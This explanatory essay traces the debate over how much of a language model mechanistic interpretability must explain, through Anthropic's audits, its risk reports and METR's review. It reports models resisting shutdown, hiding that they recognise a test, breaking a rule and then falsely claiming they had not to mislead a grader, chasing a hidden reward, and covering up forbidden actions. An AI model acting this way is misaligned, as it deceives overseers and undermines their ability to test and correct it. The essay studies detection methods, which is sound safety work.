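No developer has a proof of safety, or even a nearly complete mechanistic account, for any publicly used language model. Companies release the models anyway, and Anthropic now uses partial accounts of a model's internal workings in its checks before release. Researchers were already arguing in 2023 about how much of a network such an account would have to explain.

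### The demand for 99 per cent

In an online debate that year, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the sceptics mainly objected that researchers had explained too little of what models do. One of their examples was the induction head, a kind of attention head that completes repeated sequences. The debaters guessed that replacing such a head with a program that does only this would recover just 10–20% of the performance lost when the head is mean-ablated. If so, most of the head's contribution to performance comes from something other than completing repeated sequences.

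The sceptics had similar doubts about a neuron that activates on French text. Models have several neurons like this, and they presumably don't all do the same thing. If a researcher predicted the neuron's activity from the rule "active on French" and subtracted the prediction from its actual activity, the difference might contain much of what the model uses the neuron for.

A defender of the field cited a better-understood component, an attention head in GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to repeat earlier words. When researchers restricted the head to roughly that function, they recovered 77% of its effect on the loss, but they recovered only 30–40% with a more specific account. A sceptic replied that the right standard might be "many nines of reliability".

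The standard is this high because weak models already do most of what strong ones do. Suppose a new model has a loss of 2, an older one has a loss of 3, and ablating the new model raises its loss to 10. The older model then achieves 7 of the 8 points by which the new model improves on the ablated one. An account that recovers 87.5% of the new model's performance might therefore cover only what the older model could do, and omit every ability that makes the new one more dangerous. One sceptic roughly calculated that an account explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and concluded that an account of a large model should explain about 99%.

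The defender replied that GPT-4 probably gets some crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being 1% better at everything, and that researchers could study those things directly. The defender also argued that ablation disturbs a network in unnatural ways, so the test itself may cause some of the lost performance. The sceptic saw no reason to blame the test rather than the explanation. The defender conceded that anyone hoping to list all of a model's features, and so rule out a deceptive one, would need something like 99.9%.

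The sceptics were right that explaining a high percentage of a model can hide a failure to understand what is new in it. But explaining even 99% wouldn't rule out a rare failure, and showing that a model contains a particular mechanism requires far less. The sceptics' more useful proposal was that researchers try interpretability on practical tasks and compare the results with those of other methods.

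### A brain scan for models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was much more hopeful in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, as a doctor might before and after giving a drug. Amodei would "bet strongly" on having such a tool within five to ten years, and he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

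He thinks developers need to look inside a model because its behaviour is poor evidence about whether it deceives people. He compares testing for deception from the outside to asking people whether they are terrorists. You may learn something from how they answer, but you wouldn't rely on it.

The medical comparison suggests how a partial account could be good enough. Doctors trust MRI scans, even though no one can explain every cell in the image, because they have compared many scans with what surgeons or pathologists later found and know roughly how often a scan misses something. Researchers could come to trust a scan of a model in the same way if they tested the method on enough models with known faults.

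Amodei also suggests that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks, the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. To do that, developers would need to know they had found every route to the harmful behaviour. Amodei says Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the company had found at most about 3% of them.

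### The case against looking for mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied the following month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that a large model is a complex system like the weather, and that meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model.

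On safety, some critics of interpretability research mainly argue that a short explanation keeps the general pattern but omits the unusual cases, which are often where the danger lies. They also think the field has a poor record. One early method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, but the highlights barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

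Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, a method Hendrycks has helped to develop. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correlate with a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They note that a real MRI scan also measures activity across regions of the brain rather than tracing thoughts neuron by neuron, so Amodei's MRI comparison may favour their approach.

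The argument about unusual cases is a good reason not to declare a model safe based on a short explanation. It applies equally to representation engineering, since a pattern that tracks honesty on most prompts may fail on unusual ones. The argument from size is weaker, because explaining one particular mistake doesn't require summarizing the whole model in a paragraph. The description of the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent" looks too harsh given how Anthropic has since used interpretability.

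### Evidence of medium reliability

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has also given up on fully reverse-engineering models, but he still expects interpretability research to be useful. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that people should not expect certainty from any field of safety research. He thinks detecting deceptive models with even medium reliability would be "incredibly helpful" if developers combine it with other safeguards.

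Wiblin asked about the obvious difficulty, that deception could be in the 10% of a model that nobody understands. His introduction to the interview offers one answer, which is that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help. Suppose a tool can detect nine concepts in ten and catches each of those on 90% of its appearances. If a concept appears three times and the misses are independent, the chance of catching it at least once is

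0.9 × (1 − 0.1³) ≈ 0.90.

If the concept appeared only once, the chance of detecting it would be 81%. Repeated checks compensate for the tool's occasional misses, but they cannot raise the chance above 90%, because the tool cannot detect the other 10% of concepts, which require a different kind of safeguard.

Nanda also warned that people can misread a successful intervention. David Bau's research group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to the tower by way of Rome. Later work suggested that the edit had added a very strong new association and left the old one in place, although it had looked as if the fact had been replaced. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower to such a model and then asks where Barack Obama was born, it may answer "Rome". Nanda thinks that methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge often have the same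 fault. The model stops giving the information, but someone with full control of the model can recover it fairly easily. A developer can therefore control the behaviour in her tests without having removed the knowledge.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Nanda's team investigated a model that interfered with attempts to shut it down while it was doing maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, it stopped resisting. They concluded that the behaviour wasn't a sign of rebellion.

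In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by results. The sceptics had asked for something close to this in 2023.

### Looking for a planted flaw

Anthropic tried something like Amodei's scan in a blind experiment. As Amodei describes it, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams had to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools.

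Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later set a similar problem for AI agents, using a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had deliberately misaligned by training it to pursue an aim its users wouldn't want. Agents that could use natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, found the cause of the misalignment more often than agents with other tools. They could do so without seeing the training data responsible for it. If they had needed that data, their success might have depended little on examining the model's internals.

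In both experiments, the investigators reached their conclusion from the part of the model they had explained, together with other clues. They could leave the rest unexplained because they only had to find one flaw, and someone could check their answer. They also knew the model had a flaw. A team that examines an ordinary model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or has a flaw its tools can't detect.

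Researchers can plant flaws in a model to measure how often an audit misses them. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to openly sabotage the company. A model that hid its sabotage would be a harder test and a greater concern in an actual assessment.

### Whether a model suspects a test

Internal evidence has been particularly useful for judging other safety tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. The model scored 0% on a test of misaligned behaviour, which could mean either that it was well behaved or that it recognized the test and was careful. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being evaluated and subtracted it while the model ran. The score rose to 8%.

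The researchers concluded that the model's good score had depended partly on its suspicion. Their evidence was the effect of changing one direction while the whole network ran, so they didn't need to explain the other directions. But the 8% figure doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because subtracting a direction may disturb other things and the test scenarios aren't a sample of what users ask.

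Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations to assess its safety. One scenario tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. The model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but one description of its activations read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

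Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked the descriptions indirectly. They took activations at 50 random points in each transcript, generated a description for each, and had another model judge whether the description referred to an evaluation. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples. The researchers counted a transcript as showing suspicion if the judge found a reference to an evaluation in at least one of its 50 descriptions.

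A rule like that could easily produce false alarms. If the method wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts that should not be flagged, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged test transcripts more often, but less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The measure also changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from suspicion. These patterns held even in transcripts where the model had written almost nothing about being tested.

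This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. The evidence comes from what the descriptions pick up and from checks against different kinds of transcript. The descriptions leave out a lot, because the autoencoder covers a single layer and explains only about 61% of the variance there. But showing that the suspicion is sometimes present is enough to lower confidence in the model's good behaviour in tests. It would be harder for a developer to argue that the model had not suspected a test, since the method could miss suspicion in a transcript with no flagged descriptions.

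### A wrong answer from a tool

The audit of Opus 4.6 also examined one case to determine whether the model had meant to deceive. The user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report the tool's results accurately.

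The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which traces how features contribute to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more on its own.

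The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave the number. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to mislead the user. Two methods indicate that the model calculated 491 in advance, and the graph shows that this calculation contributed to the answer. The claim that the model had no earlier plan to deceive, however, relies on the descriptions not mentioning one, and they omit much of the model's activity and sometimes contain false details. The claim may well be right, but the omitted activity could include such a plan.

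In another case from the audit, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept referring to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" in one prompt, the model still answered in Russian. Guided by the descriptions, they guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they confirmed this by finding such data. A partial account is easier to trust when, as here, it leads to evidence that people can check without it.

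In an audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers found a more worrying example. In one training transcript, the model had to write a program without macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer instructions. It used one anyway and added a line saying it hadn't. The model gave no reason in its written output, but descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to the line as a way to mislead them.

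The program proves that the model broke the rule and misreported it, but only the descriptions suggest why. To test whether such descriptions can identify a cause, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a simpler task. A user asked for an odd number, while a line of code in the instructions showed a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted the difference between the two versions into a change in the activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change. This supports the general method but doesn't confirm what Mythos Preview was doing in the other transcript.

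### Tools that pay off sooner

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had shifted over the previous year. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the Anthropic team had mainly tried to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

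Safety assessments use partial accounts partly because full explanation has proved difficult, while translating activations into words has been more successful. The need for such accounts has also grown. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what it writes. AI systems, including Claude, have also directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, tried to cover up forbidden actions, and done other things that call for an investigation into what led the model to act as it did.

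Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. This is a sensible use of a partial account, because a monitor that misses many problems is still worth having if it catches some that other safeguards miss. Its misses would matter much more if it were the main safeguard.

Amodei's target of reliably detecting most problems by 2027 now looks ambitious. The change of priorities means that Anthropic no longer relies mainly on full explanation to meet it, but the target may still be achievable because a useful detector doesn't require a full explanation.

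### Risk reports and METR's review

Companies audit models for particular problems, but they also have to judge the overall risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025, and concludes that the risk of a model's own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

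Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more elaborate argument based on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be very good at doing harmful things unnoticed. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. The eight do not include a claim that researchers have explained most of what the models do.

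The claim closest to a statement about the models' insides is that severe, pervasive misalignment which nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons:

1. Experience with its earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
2. Experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble make it somewhat unlikely.
3. The way it trained these particular models makes it somewhat unlikely.
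4. The results of its alignment assessment make it unlikely.

The overall conclusion is stronger than any of the four reasons supports alone, so it depends on their being at least partly independent. If each reason alone would cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a fifth, four independent reasons would cut them to 1/625 of their original value, but four that could all fail together might lower them little more than one would. All four could fail if the model recognizes tests, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that such recognition may be more common than it believes.

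Evidence from activations can contribute to a model's alignment assessment, as it did for Opus 4.6, by giving reason to think some kinds of hidden misalignment are less likely. Anthropic also relies on past experience, the training process, limits on what the models can do, and safeguards.

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had concluded, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its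 methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly brief, and its authors worked only from the internal version of the report, without examining the models. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but METR says the company removed nothing and none of the conclusions changed.

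METR's agreement therefore depended on evidence other than an account of the models' mechanisms. An argument from limited capability covers the unexplained part of a network as well as the explained part. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it doesn't matter for this purpose whether some unexamined mechanism inclines it to try.

But developers measure capability by testing behaviour, and a model may be able to do more than it shows. Anthropic also lists this as a limitation in its report. The argument must also be made again for each more capable model, and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November, can do more without writing down its reasoning than earlier models.
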